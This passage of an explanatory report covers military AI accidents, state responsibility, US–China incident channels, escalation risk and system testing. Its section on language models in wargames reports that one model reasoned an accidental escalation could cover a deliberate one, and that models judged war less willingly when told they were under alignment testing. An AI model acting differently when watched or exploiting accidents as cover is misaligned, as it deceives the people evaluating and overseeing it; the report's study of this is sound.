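The circumstances made restraint easier. India had fired a single missile with no warhead, nobody died, and no other attack followed. The two countries had renewed a ceasefire in Kashmir a year earlier, so Pakistan had no particular reason to expect an attack. None of this came from a procedure for handling accidents, and restraint would have been much harder if an armed missile had landed on a town during a border crisis.

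In August 2022 India announced that its inquiry had blamed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures, and that the government had dismissed them. The air force later said in court that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged in. India had first blamed a "technical malfunction". That may have been an honest guess, but when a state names a cause before investigating and later changes it, critics can point to the contradiction. Pakistan called the findings inadequate and repeated its demand for a joint inquiry, which India never accepted.

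### Why an AI failure would be harder to explain

In both cases, investigators could eventually identify the step that went wrong. Pickering could show on a map how an officer had got a building's location wrong. When a learned model makes a mistake, there may be no such step.

Investigators could still rerun the model on the same input if they had the original sensor recording, the exact version of the model, the threshold in force that day and a record of what the operator saw. If the developers had since updated the model, or the drone had sent back only its detections, not the images, they could not repeat the failure. Centcom could not say whether AI was used in the Iraq strikes that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

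Good logs might make an AI failure easier to reconstruct than the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was. Software can record every input, score and click, which is more than most officers can remember and more than the Patriot missile system recorded in 1991. The state that used the AI would then have to decide whether to show the logs to anyone.

Sharing a military AI system's records after an accident can expose the system's weaknesses. An adversary who could examine a target-recognition model would learn which vehicles it misses and how to hide from it. Edited extracts would be safer to share, but the other side might suspect that the missing parts were the important ones. A state could publish a digital fingerprint of its records straight after the accident, which would let it prove later that nobody had altered them since. It could also let experts from a neutral country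 inspect them. Neither measure would prove that the records were complete to begin with.

A state that keeps its records secret after an incident makes its claim of an accident harder to believe, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 20 of 100 incidents are deliberate and that the state responsible always claims an accident. The claim then leaves the chance that any one incident was deliberate at 20%. Now suppose that states share their records after 64 of the 80 accidents but only 2 of the 20 deliberate acts. The chance that an incident was deliberate is then 3% (2 of 66) if the state shares its records and 53% (18 of 34) if it refuses.

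If states guard their AI systems so closely that they share records after only 16 of the 80 accidents, a refusal is much weaker evidence of a deliberate act. The chance that a refusing state acted deliberately is then 22% (18 of 82), barely different from the injured state's initial estimate. Secrecy would protect states that acted deliberately and leave most innocent states with no way to clear themselves.

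### A convenient excuse

A government testing a neighbour's defences could send a drone across the border and blame the software. The excuse is more believable for AI than for older weapons because learned models are known to fail in strange ways. A government could also protect an officer by blaming software for the officer's decision.

A state that blames a malfunction for a deliberate act admits that it fields unreliable weapons, which worries its own troops and the buyers of its arms. The excuse also becomes less credible each time. A neighbour may believe that one drone strayed by accident, but five supposed malfunctions near the same radar station look deliberate. The excuse is probably most useful for small provocations, where the victim would rather not retaliate and may welcome a reason not to.

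The same suspicion hurts states that are telling the truth. If some governments falsely blame AI for deliberate acts, the next state to have a real AI failure will find it harder to convince others that it was an accident.

### Doubts among allies

China blamed NATO as a whole for the 1999 bombing of its embassy in Belgrade, although the CIA had proposed the target and a US aircraft had bombed it. One country's mistake can therefore damage the diplomatic relations of allies that had no chance to catch it. Shared AI systems could make this more common, because one country may use another's images or target records to carry out a strike.

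An ally that doubts a system can withhold its own data, restrict how the system is used or insist on checking targets itself. Each of these slows joint operations. The ally's check also adds little if it relies on the same software and database. Germany and France decided not to adopt Maven in their own forces, which may make cooperation less convenient but could make their checks more independent.

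Allies may also want to know about failures that the owner would rather keep secret. The British crew of the Tornado shot down in 2003 died because of criteria in a US system. An ally that flies near an AI-controlled air-defence battery has a strong interest in knowing the battery's error rate, but the owner may classify that figure to keep it from enemies.

### Who is responsible in law?

A state cannot escape responsibility by blaming an AI system. The standard statement of the rules is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Courts treat much of the text as binding customary law, although it is not a treaty. Under the articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

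A military AI failure is usually simple to attribute to a state. Armed forces are part of the state, which is responsible for what they do even when they exceed their orders. If they deploy an autonomous weapon, its effects count as the result of their conduct. A state can also be responsible for the conduct of a company that operates a system on the state's instructions. In 2022 a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons confirmed that states remain responsible for wrongful acts involving such weapons.

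Whether there was a breach is harder to decide, because different rules treat mistakes differently. A missile that enters another country's airspace without permission generally infringes its sovereignty, even if nobody meant to launch it. The law of armed conflict makes more allowance for honest errors, provided that the force took every feasible precaution. The UN investigators' finding that US forces had not done so at Minab therefore matters legally.

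A state might plead force majeure, meaning that an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to meet its legal obligation. Lightning that disables a drone and sends it over a border might qualify. A navigation model that fails over snow because nobody tested it in snow probably would not, since a state cannot use this defence when its own conduct caused the situation.

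A state that breaches international law must stop the breach and make full reparation, which can include compensation and an apology. Governments often pay without admitting that they had to. The United States called its payment to the Belgrade victims voluntary, and it used similar terms when it compensated the families of those killed by the USS Vincennes.

Intent still affects how the injured state may lawfully respond. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice rejected a US claim of self-defence over a missile that had hit a US-flagged tanker off Kuwait. The court doubted that anyone had aimed the missile at that ship, because it came from too far away. A state that responds to a genuine malfunction with force may therefore be acting unlawfully, though lawyers dispute how far self-defence depends on the attacker's intent.

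Space law avoids some of these arguments. A 1972 convention requires a state to pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars. A similar rule for stray military drones would let an injured state claim its costs without proving negligence, but states have not agreed to one.

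### Hotlines, notification and rules of behaviour

A hotline helps only if one state calls to explain what happened and the other takes the call. In 1999 Jiang would not talk, and in 2022 India did not promptly explain the launch. An agreed duty to notify would address the second problem because states would no longer have to decide whether to call.

The state that owns the system should send a first warning without waiting to learn the cause of the failure. The warning could give the type of system, its last known position and heading, whether it is armed and whether the owner can still control it. The other state can check much of this on radar. A warning sent before the drone arrives is also more convincing than an admission made two days after the wreckage has appeared on television. The owner can explain the cause once investigators know it, which would avoid a change of story like India's.

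Confidence-building measures are arrangements that make military behaviour easier to predict. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two US security scholars, proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. An uncrewed boat might, for example, have to carry a signal showing that nobody is aboard and keep a minimum distance from foreign warships. Such rules would also help distinguish accidents from provocations, because a state that broke them repeatedly would find it harder to claim that it had done so by accident.

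The US and Chinese militaries already have some channels for discussing dangerous incidents. They reviewed their rules for air and sea encounters in Shanghai in November 2026, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Earlier that month, a separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington. These groups may be a better place to discuss a stray military drone than a new body for AI in general, because their members already deal with collisions and near misses.

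### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the US and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and a Chinese government statement, both quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the channel in almost the same words. The US text refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese text to "AI incidents". Neither passage defines an incident or mentions weapons.

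The channel was still being set up in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side, said the aim was for each country to warn the other promptly of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan's United Daily News, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks. By early December there was no clear public sign that the round had taken place or that the channel was working.

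*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that neither government reliably learns about incidents inside its own AI companies, and that no US federal law requires the companies to report them. This matters less for military accidents, since the armed forces usually know when they have lost a drone. But they may not want to disclose the loss, and a contractor may hold the records that explain it.

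Bessent also said that Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November, had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention military decisions. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

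Even a firm agreement of this kind would not have prevented the accidents described here, because people chose and approved the target in Belgrade and a human crew was handling the Indian missile. The understanding also covers only "major" operations, but a dispute could begin with one stray drone.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a conflict. He said governments "should do this homework before paying a terrible price". The dialogue would be a good place for officials to work through the 2022 launch as if a faulty guidance model, rather than the maintenance crew, had caused it. They could work out who in each capital would call whom, and what the caller would be allowed to say.

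## Can such failures make a crisis more dangerous?

A military AI failure can make a crisis more dangerous if it convinces a government that an attack is coming, or that escalating is the best response, before anyone finds the mistake. No such case is publicly known. The concern is based on false alarms from the Cold War, wargames with human players and experiments with language models. This evidence supports some parts of the argument better than others.

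AI failures could reduce crisis stability, the degree to which states in a confrontation lack an incentive to strike first or escalate. Relations were calm enough in 2022 for Pakistan to wait after the Indian missile landed, but during a confrontation, leaders may believe that waiting is the greater risk.

### How one failure could lead to escalation

The argument has four premises:

1. A system gives a false warning or bad advice.
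2. Leaders have little time to check it.
3. They fear losing more by waiting than by acting.
4. Each side reads the other's precautions as preparation to attack.

In a policy brief, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an AI system could escalate a crisis by feeding bad information into a decision if it is poorly trained or applied to the wrong kind of problem. CSET calls this inadvertent escalation. It also warns of accidental escalation, in which an operation that relies on AI has effects nobody foresaw.

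Plenty of evidence shows that military systems give false warnings. In 2003, for example, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Bad strategic advice is harder to document, but there are good reasons to expect it. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) explains that software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because its flight follows known physical laws. Human decisions are much harder to predict. Even weather forecasts, which draw on enormous records and well-understood physics, are reliable only about a week ahead. Surprise attacks are rare and differ from one another, so a model would have few examples to learn from.

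Some crises leave very little time to check a warning. A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in roughly ten minutes. The Vincennes and Patriot crews had even less time. But most political crises last for days or weeks, so if software wrongly reports that troops are gathering at a border, leaders can usually wait for another satellite to pass over and check the report.

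A false alarm is more dangerous in a country whose weapons are easy to destroy, because its leaders have more to lose by waiting. Leaders don't decide by formula, but a simple one illustrates the effect. Suppose they think a warning has probability *p* of being real. Acting on a false warning would cause harm *C*, and ignoring a real one would cause extra harm *L*, such as the loss of missiles they could have fired. Acting looks better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*). If the two harms are equal, leaders would act on any warning they thought more than 50% likely to be real. If most of their missiles are on submarines that would survive an attack, *L* might be only a ninth of *C*, and they would need to be more than 90% sure.

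Wargames provide some evidence that people under this pressure act on doubtful information. Schneider's *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* describes games that put players on the brink of nuclear war and gave them a new cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system. Although the players learned that the scope and duration of its effects were unclear, they routinely overestimated it, which made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely. Players with little nuclear expertise were especially prone to overestimating it. The weapon was not AI, so the games are evidence about overconfidence in new technology generally.

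One false alarm can produce what looks like several pieces of evidence if each side misreads the other's reaction. Suppose country A receives a false warning and sends its bombers into the air as a precaution. Country B sees the bombers and moves its missiles out of their shelters. A's satellites detect the missiles, and A's leaders take this as confirmation of the original warning, although B moved the missiles in response to A's bombers.

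The historical evidence for such misreading is mixed. In November 1983 the Soviet Union put some forces on higher alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared a real attack.

This kind of escalation requires all four premises to be true at once, so it should be much rarer than false warnings. But the premises are not independent, since leaders who have only ten minutes to decide are also more likely to misread what the other side is doing.

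### Three false alarms of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other US command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Exercise data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system. In the terms used earlier, this was a fault in operational data, because the software correctly displayed the data it received.

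Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and took about six minutes to conclude that the alarm was false. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not on board.

On 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the missile counts changed in no logical pattern, different command centres had different figures, and the sensors themselves showed no attack. Officers called off the alert within minutes.

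The cause was a failed computer chip, worth less than a dollar, in a communications device. To test its lines, the device continually sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos. The fault became dangerous because the specification made test messages look like warnings and did not require an adequate check for corrupted numbers. The same false alarm happened again three days later.

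Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Ground radars could not confirm it until the missiles had risen above the horizon. Petrov reported that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Investigators later attributed the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite's sensors had registered as missile exhaust.

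Most details of Petrov's reasoning come from interviews he gave years later. His report alone could not have launched Soviet missiles, because his superiors would have had to make that decision. But relations were very tense because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

In both US cases, the sensors gave officers separate evidence, but Petrov had to rely more on his expectations about how a war would begin. Those expectations helped him reach the right answer. However, a crew's expectations probably contributed to the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655, so it would be risky to depend on the next officer having the right ones.

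None of these systems used machine learning. An AI system could make the same kinds of mistake, for example if its training data did not include an unusual reflection. It could also make such mistakes harder to catch if it combined satellite and radar data into a single score. An officer who sees "80% probability of attack" may not know that the satellite has detected five missiles and the radar none. Designers can avoid this by keeping the separate readings on the screen.

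All three alarms ended safely, but that is weak evidence that the next one will. If each had carried a one in four chance of a nuclear launch, all three would still have ended safely 42% of the time (0.75³).

### Early experiments with language models

Language models raise a different problem from false warnings because staff may ask them what a government should do. Since 2024, researchers have tested the models' advice in simulated crises.

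*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight invented countries dealt with one another for 14 simulated days. One language model controlled all eight countries in each simulation. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base in three scenarios, running each model 10 times per scenario, for a total of 150 simulations.

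The team scored each action −2 for de-escalation, 0 for a neutral action, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear escalation. It therefore took 30 de-escalatory actions to offset one nuclear escalation.

All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the 14 days. GPT-3.5 changed most in the neutral scenario, where its average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Most of the other increases from start to finish were not statistically significant. In some runs, the score rose by more than half in one turn.

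GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear actions made up 0.13% to 0.21% of all actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, but about 7% for GPT-4-Base, which had not received the additional training that makes a language model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Its explanation for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Developers would not normally release such a model to the public, so the 7% figure is weak evidence of how the systems a military would buy would behave.

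Rivera's experiment did not show whether people would have done better. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave one wargame to both 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They ran 80 simulated games with each model configuration. Players advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Halfway through, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia.

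This wargame is unusually relevant to AI failures because it included a misfire. The human teams' responses depended on whether China then tried to escalate or to preserve the status quo, but not measurably on how accurate the weapon was supposed to be or how well its crew had been trained. This suggests that after an accident, the other side's reaction may matter more than the details of the system.

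GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the expert teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. In the first half, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon select targets automatically, but all three models were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. The results are mixed, although later papers sometimes summarise the study as showing that language models are more aggressive than experts.

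The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people. Their answers did not change significantly when the researchers described all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Staff who used such a model to predict what an unusual foreign leader would do might get the same prediction as for any other leader.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, let five models write their own recommendations in a similar crisis. They collected 20 answers in each of 20 simulations and used software to score how much each pair differed in meaning. Replacing words with synonyms scored 0.08, and changing the meaning scored 0.37. The team counted 0.25 or more as a real difference, and all five models gave answers that differed in meaning. For most models, rewording a question without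 changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the model's built-in randomness did.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts, varying the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Models often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

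### Newer models in simulated crises

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the exact rates are now history. Two 2026 studies show which problems remain.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers asked every question five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

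The use of nuclear weapons made up under 2% of each model's answers about escalation, and none of Claude's. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single answer can therefore be misleading. If a model recommends a nuclear option 20% of the time, an officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but an officer who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵).

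Consistency alone does not make a model safe. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, the two models in a game predicted each other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action that did not have to match it.

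Both sides sent nuclear signals in 95% of the games. These signals included alerts and posturing, so this is not the rate of nuclear use. The table converts Payne's percentages into counts. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
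| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

The first row may overstate the use of nuclear weapons. Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above the use of a tactical weapon, so a model that only threatened a strategic attack would still count as having passed the tactical level.

Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a malfunction or an unauthorised act, and told only that side. GPT-5.2 did not choose all-out war in either of its two cases. Both times, it chose a very aggressive action, and one of these accidents made the action more aggressive.

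These accidents happened in 86% of the games, although the chance on any one turn was small. With about 31 decisions in an average game, a chance of roughly 6% per decision would produce that figure. The opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accidental escalation might provide cover for a deliberate one.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when it was losing.

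Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. But only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the gap. Every game also ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat escalation as a way to win.

Both 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to single questions, but reached the tactical level in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games. Part of the gap comes from the length of the games, because a 2% chance on each of 16 turns would give a 28% chance over a whole game. The deadlines and the way Payne counted threats could explain much of the rest.

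The finding that has lasted best is inconsistency. It appeared in 2024 with free-form answers and again in 2026 with multiple-choice ones. Models also still differ greatly from one another, and their advice still changes with the country they are advising. However, the direction of that last effect has not been stable. The 2025 benchmark found more forceful advice for the United States than for Russia and China. In the 2026 benchmark, nuclear options were least common for the United States, at about 10%, and most common for North Korea, at 31%. (The later benchmark asked about different choices, and some of the gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.)

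### What the simulations can show about real crises

Small changes in wording can move the results in either direction. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera's experiment with a small model, Mistral 7B. When they told it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%. Reducing its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, cut the score by up to 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

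Their result is good evidence that a model's tendency to escalate can be changed. But they tested only one model in one scenario, and escalation still rose over the 14 days, though by less. Lowering the temperature also wouldn't solve the problem Shrivastava's team found, because a reworded question could still produce different advice. If one sentence can make a model more peaceful, a careless or aggressive instruction might make it more likely to escalate.

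Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.72 to 7.29, and every model became less willing. A model that is told the purpose of a safety test could therefore look more restrained than it would be in use.

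Other experiments may exaggerate the danger. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one country has nuclear weapons and its enemy cannot retaliate. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part after the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Those that refused might also have done so in a real crisis. According to the paper's summary of its results, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

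Multiple-choice tests also leave out moderate answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their 2026 questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. The models often combined or qualified the existing options, for example by proposing diplomacy backed by pressure.

Human experts and language models face no real consequences when they order an attack in a wargame, and a language model would have nothing to lose in a real war either. Lamparth's comparison of the two was fair in this respect, but neither group's choices show what a president would do.

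The biggest difference between the games and reality is that the models made the decisions. There is no public evidence that any state lets a language model decide whether to start a war or use a nuclear weapon, so the rates of escalation in these games are poor estimates of the risk of war. The models' inconsistency matters more, because it could also cause problems when a model only gives advice. Two staff officers could ask the same model about the same crisis, receive opposite advice, and each present it as the result of careful analysis.

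### Could better information calm a crisis?

AI could also make a crisis safer. Leaders often escalate because they do not know what the other side is doing, and software can examine far more images and signals than people can. It might identify a column of tanks as returning from an exercise, or flag a missile warning that contradicts the radar data. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* predicts that AI will improve commanders' situational awareness and reduce mistaken identifications, although it also warns of unintended escalation that leaves less room for diplomacy. Schneider also thinks AI could improve early warning.

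This argument is strongest when the software answers a factual question that people can check. In 1980, a program that compared the on-screen warning with the sensor data could have identified the false alarm almost at once. The argument is weaker when the question is what a foreign leader intends, because better images may show exactly where the missiles are without showing why somebody moved them.

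Faster analysis also gives leaders more time only if they keep the time it saves. Suppose a warning leaves ten minutes for a decision and analysts need six of them. If AI does the analysts' work in one minute, leaders have nine minutes instead of four. But if commanders respond by demanding a decision within three minutes, leaders have less time than before. This is a real possibility, because armed forces often want AI to help them act faster than their opponents. Probasco and colleagues quote a Japanese plan to speed up decisions with AI by 2027, and an Australian warning that adversaries who adopt AI may make decisions much faster.

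Better information for one side can also frighten the other. If a country's software became good at finding an opponent's mobile missile launchers, the opponent might fear losing them and feel pressure to use them early. This could happen even if the software never made a mistake.

There is no direct evidence on which effect would be larger. That probably depends on the task and on whether leaders use the software to check a warning or to respond faster. According to CSET, leaders adopt AI to reduce uncertainty, but its failures introduce a new kind of uncertainty.

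### Commitments to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

According to Jensen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have stated, in differing terms, that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

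In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes the 2022 promise broader, since it could cover warning and intelligence as well as the final order. But the promise does not define which actions are critical, so a government could still use AI to filter the reports that reach its leaders.

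These are political statements, and no inspectors check whether states follow them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no one can currently verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Verifying that a launch requires a person to act would be simpler, but governments are unlikely to let foreigners examine their nuclear command systems.

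In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, the closest known thing to an automatic launch system, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, officers in a protected bunker must still launch the missiles. Such a system can make a crisis more stable, because leaders who are sure their country could retaliate have less reason to fire early on a doubtful warning. But a false reading would be more dangerous if nobody had to confirm it before launch.

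Keeping a person in control would preserve the kind of check that worked in 1979, 1980 and 1983, but that person might still lack reliable information or enough time. CSET therefore recommends using AI for narrow questions it is well suited to answer, leaving judgements about an enemy's intentions to people, and considering a complete ban on AI for some tasks. Even narrow questions need a second source of evidence, because the Soviet satellites in 1983 only had to detect missile launches, and they gave five false alarms.

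## How can a military AI system be tested and assured?

Engineers can assure a military AI system for a stated use under stated conditions, but not for everything that might happen in a war. They need different tests for its code, its data and its operators, because a test that exposes one kind of fault usually misses the others.

Test results are only part of assurance. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides assurance into claims about what the system must do, evidence bearing on those claims, and an argument for why evidence from a test applies in the field. A test report with good scores may lack that argument.

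Engineers also distinguish verification, checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, checking that the specification suits the real task. The Patriot computer that misclassified a British Tornado in 2003 could have passed verification, but its criteria did not suit the war in Iraq, a failure of validation.

### Finding faults in code

In a code review, a programmer who did not write the code reads it and compares it with the specification. Reviewers can catch mistakes that no tool would recognise, such as a valid formula that calculates the wrong quantity. But they get tired, and tend to overlook more when they have more code to read.

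Static analysis uses a program to examine code without running it. The program can report a variable that nobody set, or list every place where the code converts clock time. If programmers have labelled their quantities with units, it can also report an instruction that adds feet to metres. The program raises false alarms, which somebody has to sort through.

In formal verification, engineers state a requirement mathematically and prove that the program meets it for every permitted input. Browne and Bailey suggest proving that a weapon "will not fire unless target is classified as hostile with >99% confidence". Such a proof would cover the firing rule but not the classifier. If the classifier were as overconfident as the one in the 2021 Air Force trial, the weapon could meet the requirement and still fire at the wrong vehicle.

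Nobody can formally define a lorry in terms of pixels, so engineers can usually prove only narrow properties of a vision model, for example that a slight change in brightness will not change the label of one particular image.

Endurance tests expose faults that build up over time. Testers leave the system running for longer than any crew is likely to, then check that it still works. A 100-hour test would probably have revealed the Patriot's clock error if the testers had simulated an incoming Scud at the end.

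Simulation lets testers try situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, and repeat them after every change to the software. Browne and Bailey recommend tools that automatically re-run the tests whenever developers update a model. But simulated tests, like synthetic training images, include only what somebody thought to build in.

### Checking the data

A provenance record lists each image's source, the sensor that took it, who labelled it and any later changes. With this record, developers can keep pictures of the same lorry from appearing in both the training set and the test set. They can also find and remove every image from a camera that turns out to be faulty.

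In a label audit, a second person labels a random sample without seeing the first person's labels. Disagreements show where the instructions are unclear, but agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are correct when both people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two people each decide whether images show a launcher, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of the images (0.9² + 0.1²), and only about 1.2% of the agreed labels will be wrong. If they learned the same mistake from the same manual, they could agree on every image and mislabel 10% of them.

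Testers also need to check that the test set covers the system's operating conditions. Five conditions, such as terrain, season, weather, time of day and altitude, with four settings each, give 1,024 combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 combinations includes every possible pair of settings. Testing those 16 could expose a model that fails in snow at dusk, but might miss one that fails only in snow at dusk from low altitude.

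After deployment, drift monitoring compares incoming data with the data used in development. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes software that measures the distance between the distributions of the two datasets and raises an alert when that distance exceeds a threshold. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes counting how often each operating condition occurs and using the counts to update the estimated risk. Vehicles in a fleet can pool their counts, so the estimate reflects actual conditions sooner. If snow has become common, developers who measured accuracy separately in snow and desert can use the counts to recalculate the expected accuracy.

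A drift monitor may raise no alert when only the meaning of the images changes, for example when civilians start driving a type of lorry that only the army used to drive.

### Trials with real operators

Testers have to watch the people who will use a system to find out whether they will catch its errors. The trial should use the real screens, a normal workload and a realistic time limit, and the testers should plant errors in it. They should record how often operators accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones. They also need to test the operators without the system, because an operator and a system together can do worse than either alone.

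Testers would find it hard to make the errors as rare as they would be in service. In the earlier example, an operator sees 50 classifications per shift from a system that gets one in 10,000 wrong. To observe 100 errors at that rate, testers would need a million classifications, or 20,000 shifts. If they planted an error in every hundredth classification, they would need only 200 shifts. But an operator who sees an error every other shift will probably stay more alert than one who sees one every 200 shifts, or about once a year.

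Testers could vary the rate of planted errors and measure how quickly performance falls as errors become rarer. They would still have to guess performance at a rate of one error in 10,000.

Test results for one time limit may not apply to another. Richard and colleagues cite studies of people supervising remote vehicles, in which the time available was one of the strongest predictors of whether they took over successfully, and often mattered more than experience. A trial that gives analysts two minutes per target is therefore weak evidence of how they would do with 20 seconds.

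Commanders may be misled if they judge a system in use by how often operators approve its recommendations. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise when the system improves, but also when approval becomes routine. They recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. Planting errors among the recommendations would also help, since an operator who approves the errors is not checking properly.

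### How many trials are enough?

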